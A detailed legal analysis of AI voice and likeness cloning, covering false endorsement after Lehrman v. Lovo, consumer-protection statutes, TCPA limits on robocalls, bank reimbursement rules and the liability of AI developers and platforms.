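Lawyers disagree about whether an endorsement claim needs a mark. Buckland and Chelliah (2026) write in *Much Ado About McConaughey* that it does not. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, Judge Oetken read the Second Circuit's cases as requiring a distinctive mark, or an identity that works like one. The two voice actors did not argue for an exception, and their claim failed because they did not meet this requirement.

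### The voice as product

Lovo, which had sold clones of the actors' voices under invented names, argued that the Lanham Act cannot protect a voice alone. Oetken saw no reason to treat voices differently from images. Lovo also objected that the actors were not celebrities, but Oetken answered that the statute requires likely confusion, not fame. A completely anonymous face could not support the claim, since nobody infers that a stranger is endorsing anything. But Lehrman and Sage had alleged that clients knew and sought out their voices, which was enough at that stage.

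Lehrman and Sage lost their false endorsement claim because their voices were the service they sold, and a mark normally identifies the source of a product rather than being the product itself. Clients pay them to read scripts, partly for their tone, timbre and delivery, and then own the recordings. One of the actors' own witnesses had complained that cloning "waters down the actor's product". Judge Oetken thought one might see the celebrity endorsement cases as an exception, because celebrities sell their identity.

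Oetken compared the actors' claim with a manufacturer's attempt to protect the design of its goods, such as a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin. People buy the shaker because they like penguins, and few take its shape as a sign of who made it. The manufacturer therefore has to prove secondary meaning, with evidence such as advertising spending, consumer studies or press coverage. The actors had alleged almost no such evidence.

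His main precedent was *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), in which MacMillan had put three photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Ruth's daughters lost, although they owned a trademark in his name for paper goods. Buyers would recognize Ruth, but the photographs showed them what was in the calendar, not who had made or approved it. An older case about Elvis Presley made the same distinction. His estate could not claim his likeness in general, but a picture of him singing in a jumpsuit, which had been used for years in advertising and promotion, probably could serve as a mark.

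Oetken also worried that Sage's theory would let her sue a new actor who happened to sound like her, since the Act requires neither intent nor an exact match. Woody Allen's case was different because the lookalike was used to make people think of Allen, while the new actor would only be doing the same job as Sage.

This worry comes from *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited an old television series about the Second World War, whose copyright had expired, and sold it as its own work. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods in section 43(a) means the producer of the physical goods, not the creator of their content, because otherwise trademark law would in effect create a perpetual copyright. Copyright law deliberately allows imitations of a recording, and Oetken did not want the actors to use trademark law to gain the control that copyright denies them.

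The sound-alike problem is a good reason to reject the actors' broad theory, but it does not apply to Lovo, which copied Sage's voice on purpose. The Lanham Act does not distinguish well between accidental resemblance and deliberate copying because intent is at most one factor in the test for confusion. Publicity law does this better because *Midler* requires deliberate imitation and New York's statute protects a person's own voice.

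According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), a voice clone does not support a false endorsement claim if nobody uses it to endorse or promote anything. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the complaint alleged that Lovo used Lehrman's clone in its own advertisements. Even in those advertisements, listeners heard only a narrator called Kyle Snow, and people rarely think an advertisement's narrator is personally vouching for the product. Judge Oetken did not reach the question of confusion because he had already found no protectable mark.

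### False advertising

The actors also sued under section 43(a)(1)(B), which prohibits false advertising and requires no mark. The plaintiff must show that a false or misleading claim about the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods or services was material and caused the plaintiff to lose sales or goodwill.

Lovo had promised its customers all commercial rights in the cloned voices. That promise may well have been false, since Oetken held that customers who use the clones commercially can be liable under New York's publicity statute. But he ruled that the promise concerned the license, not the voice. A customer who paid for Kyle Snow got the voice Lovo had described, though perhaps not the right to use it. Other courts in New York and California had rejected similar claims, partly because plaintiffs could otherwise get around *Dastar* by presenting complaints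 about permission as false advertising. A 2024 New York decision allowed a similar claim against a seller of simulated golf that had allegedly said it had licenses from famous courses. Buyers could have understood those licenses as the courses' endorsement.

The actors' other Lanham Act theories also failed. The invented names were not false advertising because Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones. The alleged suggestion that the actors had partnered with Lovo merely repeated their false endorsement claim. The actors also attributed their lost work to the clones' low price and easy availability, not to false statements in Lovo's advertising. Lovo's promise of commercial rights did support a claim under New York's consumer-protection law, which is not limited to the four subjects covered by the Lanham Act's false advertising provision.

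### Applying the test

False endorsement is easiest to show when a supplement advertisement uses a cloned celebrity. In 2022 the actress Mayim Bialik sued over fake endorsements for products containing CBD, a compound found in cannabis. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay Advised* (2022), she brought claims for false association and false advertising, along with Florida publicity claims, and won a temporary order barring the defendants from using her name or likeness. People know who Bialik is, and the advertisements sold a product by making them believe she approved of it. Her case did not depend on AI, but a cloned voice would have made likely confusion even easier to show. The main difficulty in such cases is finding the sellers.

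An unknown teacher has much less protection than a celebrity. If a fake video mocks her and sells nothing, section 43(a) does not apply. If it shows her praising a weight-loss pill, it may deceive viewers about the pill, but viewers who do not know her can hardly be mistaken about her approval. The false-advertising provision will not help her either, because in 2014 the Supreme Court limited it to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales.

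Targeted advertising may make it easier for private people to win false endorsement claims. *Navigating the Identity Thicket* (Rothman, 2022) notes that marketers can now use an ordinary person's identity to sell to that person's online friends. *False endorsement collides with ad tech in US case* (Ritti, 2026) reports on a college freshman in Tennessee who sued the operators of the messaging app Meete in April, accusing them of putting ten seconds of one of her TikTok videos into a sexually charged advertisement. If such an advertisement runs mainly near her campus, many viewers may recognize her. A private person could sometimes win if courts measured recognition among those viewers, but it is unclear whether they will do that or measure it among consumers at large. Her clip was real, but a replica would raise the same question.

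*Lovo* involves a voice clone sold under another name, which federal and state law treat differently. Under New York's publicity statute, Oetken refused to let an invented name excuse the copying. Under the Lanham Act, the invented name helps the defendant because it makes listeners less likely to connect the product with the actor.

Attaching a real name strengthens the claim. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) describes a suit in which 14 news organizations accuse the AI company Cohere of generating articles they never published and attributing them to the organizations under their registered trademarks. A different judge on the court that decided *Lovo* refused to dismiss the trademark claims. By the same logic, a fabricated column under a real journalist's byline probably fits section 43(a) better than an unnamed clone of her voice.

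A famous voice can support a false endorsement claim even when the speaker is not named, though not always. The student article *Iconic Voices and AI* treats *Lovo* as the best guide to whether Morgan Freeman could sue over imitations of his voice. If an insurance advertisement used a clone of his voice, many listeners would recognize him and some would assume that he had agreed to it. If a company offered the clone in a voice library, Freeman could face the same objection as Ruth's daughters, that customers are buying the voice itself.

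Openly labeling a replica as AI does not rule out false endorsement. Viewers learn from the label how the video was made, but not whether the person in it agreed. Randy Travis approved the song made with a replica of his voice, so listeners cannot infer from an AI label that a singer was not involved. In the Woody Allen case, one version of the advertisement credited the lookalike agency in small print, which the judge found wholly inadequate. She wanted a bold notice that the man was a lookalike and that Allen had no connection with the product. An AI replica probably needs an equally explicit notice. A label can still defeat a false-advertising claim, as Lovo's openness about its clones did.

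Some celebrities are now registering marks to prepare for such disputes. Matthew McConaughey has registered eight, including the sound of his catchphrase "alright alright alright" and short clips of him standing on a porch or sitting in front of a Christmas tree. Buckland and Chelliah note that he could already sue for false endorsement, and that he still has to show that the public sees the clips and the catchphrase as signs of his brand. They think that the registrations, if valid, could protect his voice and likeness broadly within the fields they name, such as entertainment and self-help, but would largely duplicate the claims he already has. Courts disagree about whether a person's likeness in general can be a mark. In a suit over an art print, another federal appeals court held that Tiger Woods could not claim every image of himself as a trademark. A court that followed that ruling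 might find that McConaughey's registrations do not cover a clone that never says the catchphrase, and he would then need the false endorsement claim.

### Expressive works

*Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989) gives filmmakers and satirists a special defense. Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two dancers who used to imitate her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit ruled that the title of an artistic work is lawful unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. Other courts later applied this test well beyond titles.

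In *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023), which concerned a squeaking dog toy called Bad Spaniels that was shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that the *Rogers* defense is not available to a defendant who uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods. The ordinary test for confusion then applies, and the defendant can still argue that buyers will recognize the parody. A comedy show that uses an AI replica of a senator in one sketch is not using the senator as its brand, so it should keep the *Rogers* defense. A company that names its AI narrator after an actor probably loses it.

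Courts disagree about when a person's likeness functions as a mark. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2026) ruled on a suit by Upper Deck, a trading-card company with an exclusive license to Michael Jordan's name and likeness, against Pixels, a website that prints and sells images its users upload, including a $70 framed copy of a Jordan rookie card. The judge rejected the *Rogers* defense because the pictures contained Jordan's marks and so, in the judge's view, identified a source. The judge rejected Pixels' transformative-use defense to the right-of-publicity claim for the same reason. Tushnet calls this "Bad reasoning all around".

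The view that merely showing a celebrity counts as trademark use is hard to reconcile with *Pirone*, where the photographs of Ruth were simply the contents of the calendar. Under that view, the maker of almost any realistic replica of someone who owns marks in their likeness would lose the *Rogers* defense, even in plain commentary. The maker could still argue that nobody was confused, but lack of confusion is not a defense to a right of publicity claim.

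Unlike California's section 3344, the Lanham Act has no blanket exemption for political campaigns. Morgan Lewis' *Campbell's Stipulated Order Reinforces Trademark Protection in Political Speech* (2025) describes a candidate nicknamed "Soup" who accepted a court order after Campbell's sued over campaign materials that resembled its packaging. The order is weak authority because she agreed to it and no court tested her defenses. An impersonated candidate would often have a harder case than Campbell's, because viewers must think she approved the message, and few will think she approved an attack on herself.

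### Conduct abroad

The Lanham Act also covers only use of a mark in domestic commerce. The Supreme Court held in *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023) that confusion among Americans is not enough if the use happened abroad. It set aside an award of about $96 million that an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment had won from foreign companies, mostly for sales outside the United States.

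The Act presumably still covers a seller in another country who aims a fake endorsement at Americans and ships pills to them, but a court may have to limit its order. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Dmarcian, Inc. v. DMARC Advisor BV* summarizes a dispute in which a Dutch company copied an American company's website and pursued its customers. After *Abitron*, a North Carolina court had to modify its injunction against the Dutch company.

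The same limit could decide an AI case in North Carolina. State senator DeAndrea Salvador gave a TED talk in 2018 about the cost of energy. An agency in Brazil used the footage in an advertisement for Consul, a Whirlpool appliance brand. *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (Axios, 2025) reports that the agency added a line about São Paulo in what seemed to be her voice. The advertisement won a top prize at the Cannes advertising festival, which later withdrew the award. Salvador is suing Whirlpool and the agency's parent company, Omnicom, for false endorsement, among other claims.

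The defendants argue that the advertisement was for Brazilians and that a North Carolina court lacks jurisdiction over them. Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026) reports that in May the judge let Salvador request certain records and question up to five witnesses on jurisdiction, and left the motion to dismiss undecided. Even if the court keeps the case, *Abitron* requires some use in American commerce, and neither a campaign in Brazil nor an entry at a French festival obviously qualifies. Her best hope may be evidence that the advertisement also circulated in the United States. Another difficulty is that few Brazilian appliance buyers are likely to have recognized a North Carolina state senator.

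### Who should control an identity

Scholars disagree about how far trademark law should protect personal interests such as autonomy and dignity. Rothman argues that it has always done more than prevent confusion about goods, and that courts have long given special treatment to marks made from a person's name or likeness, partly to protect those interests. On this view, section 43(a) is a natural basis for a claim by someone whose identity a company has taken. Oetken cited her for the point that personal marks involve fundamental rights in a way that ordinary brands do not.

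Tushnet is more worried about trademark law's expansion. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), she welcomes the requirement that a plaintiff's voice work as a mark. She adds that courts should admit they are making a policy choice here, not just observing how consumers think. She thinks a celebrity in an advertisement is better understood as selling endorsement services, which would make the persona a mark for those services without any special exception. Mark Lemley (2019), reviewing Rothman's book on publicity rights, likewise favors a "trademark-like right against deception" because he finds the right of publicity too broad and too hostile to free speech.

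The disagreement matters most for replicas that deceive nobody, such as an explicit video that every viewer knows is fake. Rothman's account explains why the woman depicted has been wronged, but section 43(a) requires a likelihood of confusion, and Rothman does not propose amending the section. Extending it to cover her would also cover Oetken's innocent sound-alikes. Tushnet's caution seems right for this statute, so the woman would have to rely on other laws.

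Rothman also worries that people may not hold the rights to their own names and likenesses. Trademark rights can usually be transferred, and many people claim that publicity rights can too. Tiger Woods's marks belong to a company that he appears to control. Rothman raises the possibility that he could sell it, or lose it in a bankruptcy or divorce. The new owner might then use his name and likeness as it pleased and perhaps even try to stop him from using them.

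Oetken gave two examples of disputes over rights in a person's name. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society before he died, and the Society successfully used section 43(a)(1)(A) against his granddaughter over the use of his name and likeness in her business. A trial court ordered the bridal designer Hayley Paige Gutman to hand control of her social media accounts to the company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court later set aside part of the ruling.

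AI makes such a transfer more dangerous for performers. A company that holds an actor's name, likeness and voice could license a replica for work that the actor would refuse, and might claim that the actor's own competing replica is an infringement. Consumers would have little reason to complain, since the company would have approved the product. Tushnet doubts that the law on assigned skills and names has much to do with voice clones. But Upper Deck's suit shows that a licensee can already sue in its own name over Jordan's identity, and Jordan's agreement is not part of the test for confusion.

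Rothman would limit the transfer of marks that are inseparable from a person and let only natural persons bring claims based on personality. Those limits would help performers more than a broader definition of "mark" would, because they would apply even to an actor who signed a bad contract years before voice cloning existed.

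## Consumer-protection claims by people who were deceived

The right of publicity and the false endorsement claim belong to the person imitated. Someone who bought a product because an AI imitation of a celebrity recommended it can sue the seller for fraud, but has to prove that the seller knowingly lied and that believing the lie was reasonable. State consumer-protection statutes are easier to use because they generally do not require proof that the seller meant to deceive, and some do not require proof that the buyer relied on the false statement. According to testimony by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers (2026), every state has passed such a law in the past 60 years, and these laws let consumers seek remedies alongside state agencies. Legislatures kept the wording broad to cover new ways of cheating customers.

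### New York's sections 349 and 350

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law prohibits deceptive practices in business, and section 350 prohibits false advertising. Under either section, a private plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's conduct was consumer-oriented, that it was materially misleading, and that it injured the plaintiff.

Conduct is consumer-oriented if it could affect other consumers similarly. An advertisement shown to thousands of people easily qualifies, but a dispute over one negotiated contract does not, especially if the contract was a large deal between experienced parties, such as the sale of a sports stadium.

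Conduct is materially misleading if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances. This is easier to show when the clone is more convincing. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

Injury is harder to prove. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers sued cigarette makers over what they had said about nicotine, and New York's highest court held that a deceptive sale is not in itself an injury. The buyer must have received less than she paid for or lost something else. The fan who paid for cookware after seeing a fake Taylor Swift endorsement and received nothing clearly meets this test. A buyer who received a good pan may not, unless she can show that the fake endorsement raised the price.

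Private suits in New York also cover only deception, while the laws of 42 other jurisdictions go further, according to Protect Borrowers' *Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026). In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill, described in Hines (2026), that added unfair and abusive practices to the state's law, but only the attorney general can sue over them. This limit matters for AI impersonation because a business that sells voice clones without checking for consent may be acting unfairly even if its advertising is true. A private victim in New York cannot sue on that ground under section 349.

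### When the imitated person sues

These statutes seldom help the person imitated, because that person has usually bought nothing. The models who lost their false endorsement claims in *Electra* had also sued the strip clubs under New York's consumer law. The Second Circuit rejected that claim too, because it saw a private dispute over harm to the people in the photographs, with no comparable effect on consumers.

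In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the two voice actors made two versions of the claim. The first relied on Lovo's assurances to them about how it would use the recordings. Judge Oetken rejected it because the actors were selling recordings rather than acting as consumers, and Lovo had made each promise to one person in a private negotiation.

Their fraud claims over the same promises also failed. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim actually lost, which excludes lost profits and emotional distress, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. Oetken added that making a promise with no intention of keeping it ordinarily supports a claim for breach of contract, not a separate fraud claim.

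The second version relied on Lovo's promise to give subscribers full commercial rights. Oetken thought the promise was correct under federal copyright and trademark law, but that the product was worth less than promised because subscribers could be liable under New York's publicity statute. He distinguished *Electra* because the clubs had used the models' pictures themselves, while Lovo resold the voices to the public and exposed every subscriber to the same legal risk.

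Lovo objected that the actors were not its customers and that nobody had misled them. In New York, however, a business can sue a competitor for winning away its customers through deception. Oetken accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Lovo could take the actors' clients only because it appeared to offer voices that the clients could lawfully use. The actors did not have to name any subscriber who had lost money.

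This link may be hard to prove. A client who learned that the "Kyle Snow" voice was legally risky might have picked another of Lovo's voices instead of hiring Lehrman. The theory also depends on which right the seller misdescribed, as Oetken noted that federal copyright law would have preempted a similar claim about a false copyright license.

Few victims of AI impersonation could bring the same claim as the actors. A teacher whose replica praises a weight-loss pill does not compete with the pill's seller. A celebrity who sells endorsements has a better argument, and could point out that a fake giveaway harms the public more than a strip club's flyer does. She would still need to show that she lost business because of the deception.

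The actors' complaint also proposes a class of Lovo's subscribers, who are much closer to the usual plaintiff under sections 349 and 350. They bought from an identifiable company, unlike the fan who paid for the fake cookware, and the product was allegedly worth less than advertised.

### Differences among the states

*Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* concludes that probably no two states have identical statutes. All states let consumers sue in some form, so the important differences are in the conditions they set. Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws* summarizes each state's rules, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) grades each statute, though states have amended their laws since then. The table compares five states.

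| State | What a private plaintiff must show | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Consumer-oriented deception and an injury; no proof of reliance | Covers deception only |
| Arizona | A false promise or misrepresentation connected with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, and a resulting injury | Punitive damages only for especially bad conduct |
| Arkansas | Actual financial loss caused by relying on the unlawful practice | Generally no class actions in state court |
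| Texas | Reliance, and economic loss or mental anguish | Excludes business plaintiffs with large assets |
| Alabama | A purchase for personal, family or household use, and monetary loss | Exempted banks, insurers and regulated utility activities as of 2018 |

People who paid because they believed a clone was the real person should rarely have trouble proving reliance. The loss requirement excludes more people. A viewer who gave her home address and bank details to a fake Swift, then spent a weekend changing accounts, may have no financial loss that an Arkansas court would recognize.

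The ban on class actions may matter even more because most individual losses are small. A thousand Arkansans who each lost $30 have $30,000 in claims together, but hardly any would sue alone.

Other limits exclude some victims of AI impersonation. The multinational company deceived by the fake video call was not buying anything for a household. Neither was the parent who wired bail money after hearing a son's cloned voice, and a court might well decide that no sale or advertisement took place. Both still have fraud claims, but they lose any advantages the consumer statute offers, such as minimum damages or lawyers' fees.

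Alabama's exemption for banks matters a great deal if a victim argues that the bank misled customers about its fraud safeguards, but hardly at all in a suit against the scammer.

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommended in *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* that states stop requiring proof of monetary injury and revive private enforcement. Businesses reasonably object that dropping the injury requirement could allow class actions on behalf of people who saw a misleading advertisement and ignored it. This objection is weaker when the deception is a stolen identity, because honest businesses don't need leeway to use one. A state could drop the requirement only for AI impersonation.

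### Robocalls in a cloned voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law, lets a person sue over an unwanted call without proving deception or loss. The Act prohibits most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to reach cellphones and homes without the recipient's consent. The recipient can recover $500 for each violation, and the court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

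In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because no person is speaking the words (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). JD Supra points out that the ruling only applies the existing consent rules to calls using these voices, although the FCC's headline announced that it had made them illegal. For telemarketing, the rules require written consent. *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) adds that a caller cannot escape the rules by having a live agent operate the artificial voice.

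The Act applies equally whether a call uses a clone of the recipient's son's voice or a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody. It protects the person called, so the son has no claim under it.

The best-known case arose from New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had an associate clone President Biden's voice for a message telling Democrats to save their votes for November. The FCC counted 9,581 calls, which displayed the phone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party, without her consent. Three voters and the League of Women Voters sued. All three voters had realized the call was fake and voted anyway, so they would have had no claim under a statute that required reliance or financial loss.

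In March 2025, a federal judge in New Hampshire refused to dismiss the claims against two of the robocall companies in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation. The companies had argued that Kramer was responsible for the calls. The judge relied on the FCC's view that a company can be liable if it is deeply involved in placing particular calls, or if it knowingly lets clients use its system for unlawful ones. Voice Broadcasting had allegedly suggested adding a line that told recipients how to opt out.

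The companies also argued that political calls to landlines do not require consent. The judge did not decide whether these calls were exempt, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out, and this message sent people to Sullivan's personal number. The companies later settled.

Kramer never answered the suit. In October 2025 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended awarding each voter $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state election law, then tripling each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted deliberately. She based that finding largely on evidence from the FCC, which had already investigated Kramer and fined him $6 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in November the court ordered him to pay, and that he says he will pay neither the voters' $22,500 nor the fine. He cites his acquittal on criminal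 charges, but civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

If all 9,581 calls had led to awards under the TCPA, Kramer would have owed between $4.8 million and $14.4 million. The Act therefore works best against businesses that can pay and want to keep operating. Mondaq's *Let's Be Real* describes a plaintiff who says a company left him at least five AI-generated voice messages without his consent. Awards for five messages would total $2,500 to $7,500. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action against law firms that allegedly used AI calls to find clients.

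### The FCC's ruling after *McLaughlin*

Federal trial judges used to treat the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges must decide for themselves what the statute means, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). A company sued over AI calls can now ask the judge to reject the FCC's 2024 ruling.

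TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that this will not help the company much, because Congress itself wrote the word "artificial". That seems right for a voice that software generates from text, but it is less clear for live voice conversion, where software makes a scammer sound like someone's daughter as he speaks. The FCC's main reason does not quite fit there, because a person is speaking the words, although the voice the listener hears is artificial in the ordinary sense.

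Courts have already disagreed with the FCC on other points. The law firm Kelley Drye reports that a federal court in Maryland rejected the agency's written-consent rule in March 2026. In August the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, held that text messages are not "telephone calls" for private suits over do-not-call violations, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls Under TCPA's* (2026). Courts in Pennsylvania have ruled the opposite way, and Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Message Received* (2026) quotes one that gave the FCC's view "considerable weight".

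A January 2026 ruling from the Ninth Circuit may be the most awkward one for victims of voice clones. A man sued after he received an automated campaign text with a video that downloaded to his phone and contained a recorded voice. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit rules Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not prohibit texts* (2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal of his suit. Under that ruling, someone who clones a candidate's voice could probably avoid the rule on artificial voices by texting the clip instead of calling.

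State law fills part of this gap. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that Texas extended its telephone-solicitation statute to text messages in September 2025, with a private claim that can triple the damages. But the statute covers sales pitches, so it is unlikely to apply to a political clip.

The FCC could also loosen its rules. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a petition by the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including calls in AI-generated voices. Rouzer (2026) warns in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that this could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. Fraud and voter intimidation would remain illegal if the FCC granted the petition, but recipients of a call impersonating a candidate could lose the claim that requires the least proof.

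### Recovering money from banks and payment apps

A victim who cannot find the scammer can still ask the bank for a refund. Whether the bank has to refund the money depends mainly on who made the transfer.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers from their accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without permission and the consumer got no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who does not report within 60 days of receiving a statement can lose everything taken later. The bank must investigate, and the customer can sue if it breaks the rules.

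Suppose a scammer calls a father in his son's cloned voice. If the scammer persuades the father to read out a passcode and then uses it to empty the account, the transfer is unauthorized, because the official commentary on Regulation E covers access that a thief gets by fraud. If the scammer instead uses the same lie to persuade the father to send the same amount himself through his banking app, the father authorized the transfer, and the bank normally owes him nothing.

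The father is no better off if he sends the money by wire, as the caller demanded in the $9,000 bail case. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, generally governs wire transfers instead of Regulation E, and it also leaves the customer with the loss from a payment he authorized. The receiving bank can usually rely on the account number unless it knows that the name doesn't match. The father's best chance is to call his bank before the scammer withdraws the money. Companies are in the same position because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts.

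Credit cards offer more protection. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even though she authorized the payment, if she writes to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. The fan who paid for the cookware by credit card may therefore get her money back without suing anyone. This is presumably one reason scammers prefer wires, cryptocurrency and gift cards.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom scammers trick into sending domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. American banks object to such rules because customers might become careless or file false claims. Carelessness is less of a concern with cloned voices, since they can fool even a careful parent. False claims are a more serious problem because a bank cannot easily check what a customer heard on the phone. Still, the bank that holds the scammer's account can see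 money arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes, which victims cannot see.

New York's suit against Early Warning Services, which operates the bank-owned instant payment service Zelle, is the main US test of how far a payment service must protect its users. Attorney General Letitia James accuses the company of enabling more than $1 billion in scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). In July 2026 a state judge refused to dismiss the case. *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Zelle will appeal.

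The Zelle suit does not give individual users a claim, but it may help them indirectly. If the courts decide that Zelle deceived customers by presenting itself as safe, a customer who lost money could make the same argument under section 349. If the operator's only fault was building a service without adequate safeguards, private plaintiffs in New York would again have no claim under that section, because the law lets only the attorney general sue over practices that are merely unfair.

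## When AI developers and platforms are liable

A victim who can't recover the money from the scammer or the bank may seek damages from the companies whose software made the fake or whose network spread it. Unlike most scammers, these companies can be found and have money to pay a judgment. The ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that plaintiffs are shifting their attention to them. Technology companies used to win by arguing that they only hosted what users made. A few judges have weakened this defense, mostly on motions to dismiss, but some of the plaintiffs who got past it have lost anyway, so a lawyer quoted in the article seems too optimistic in saying that the defense is "falling apart".

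A plaintiff has to show that the company broke the law itself or helped someone else break it. If the company invokes section 230, the plaintiff usually also has to show that the company helped create the fake.

### The company's own use

Lovo is open to a direct claim because it allegedly chose Paul Lehrman's voice, cloned it and sold the clone. With most cloning services, the customer chooses the voice, uploads a recording of it and types a script. If the customer clones a stranger's voice, the service can argue that the customer used the stranger's identity and that the service only supplied software.

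Platforms make the same argument about advertisements, and Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has spent years challenging it. Starting in 2019, he learned of Facebook advertisements, some with deepfake videos, in which he appeared to endorse cryptocurrency schemes. Investigators he hired traced the advertisers to Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. Some victims had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Forrest complained to a Meta executive, wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and in 2021 sued Meta in California.

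California's common law requires Forrest to prove that Meta itself used his identity and gained an advantage from it. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California let that claim proceed in his *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Meta cited a case in which Facebook had merely run unrelated advertisements next to pages that criticized a plaintiff's business. Pitts distinguished that case because Forrest alleges that Meta's software helped produce the offending advertisements.

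Meta also argued that it gained nothing from Forrest's face in particular. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), the Ninth Circuit rejected a baseball pitcher's claim against a magazine publisher over a beer advertisement because the publisher's fee did not depend on what the advertisement showed. Forrest answered that Meta earns more when users engage with an advertisement, and that users engage more when it shows someone famous. Pitts accepted this for purposes of the motion. The argument would be much weaker for an unknown teacher, whose face probably draws no more clicks than a stock photograph.

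### Helping someone else

A company that has not used anyone's identity may still be liable for helping a user do so. The rule is clearest in trademark law, where a supplier is liable if it deliberately encourages infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

The leading case on online services is *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). The jeweler Tiffany sued because a large share of the "Tiffany" silver on eBay was counterfeit. eBay knew this generally, but it removed the listings that Tiffany reported. The Second Circuit ruled for eBay on contributory infringement, holding that a service is liable only if it knows or has reason to know which particular listings are infringing. The court added that a service cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

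A voice-cloning company that knows some of its customers are impostors, but not which ones, is in roughly the position eBay was in when Tiffany sued it. Once an actor's lawyer identifies a customer who is selling pills with the actor's voice, the company takes a serious risk if it keeps serving that customer. But the actor has to find each fake first, and the seller can open another account the next day. Tiffany could pay people to search eBay for counterfeits, which a private person cannot afford to do. A private person also rarely has a mark, and so may not have a trademark claim.

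State law offers a broader claim for aiding and abetting. In California, the defendant must know that someone else is committing a wrong and give that person substantial help. The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to a company when only its software has processed the material.

### Section 230 and generated output

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". This protects a service that merely hosts content, even when the content is an impersonation. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), the Ninth Circuit rejected an actress's suit against a dating site over a fake profile that someone else had posted of her, although the site's questionnaire had shaped the profile. The service keeps this protection even after it receives a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997),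 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that the company had been too slow to take down hoax posts about a man who had reported them. A platform that ignores a report of a fake can therefore keep its immunity from most state-law claims, but ignoring the report could make it liable in a trademark case.

Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, thinks a platform's position is strongest when a user makes a fake with another company's tool and only posts it on the platform. The platform's position is harder to assess when its own model generates the content, because Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The user who wrote the prompt and the company whose model answered it could therefore both qualify.

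Developers who claim section 230 protection rely on the idea of a neutral tool. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied that protection to a housing site for questions that forced users to state discriminatory preferences, but protected the site's blank box for additional comments. A prompt box looks similar because it is also empty and asks for nothing unlawful. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about Meta's advertising tools, argue that section 230 should protect a generative tool as a neutral tool because it works the same way whatever its user intends.

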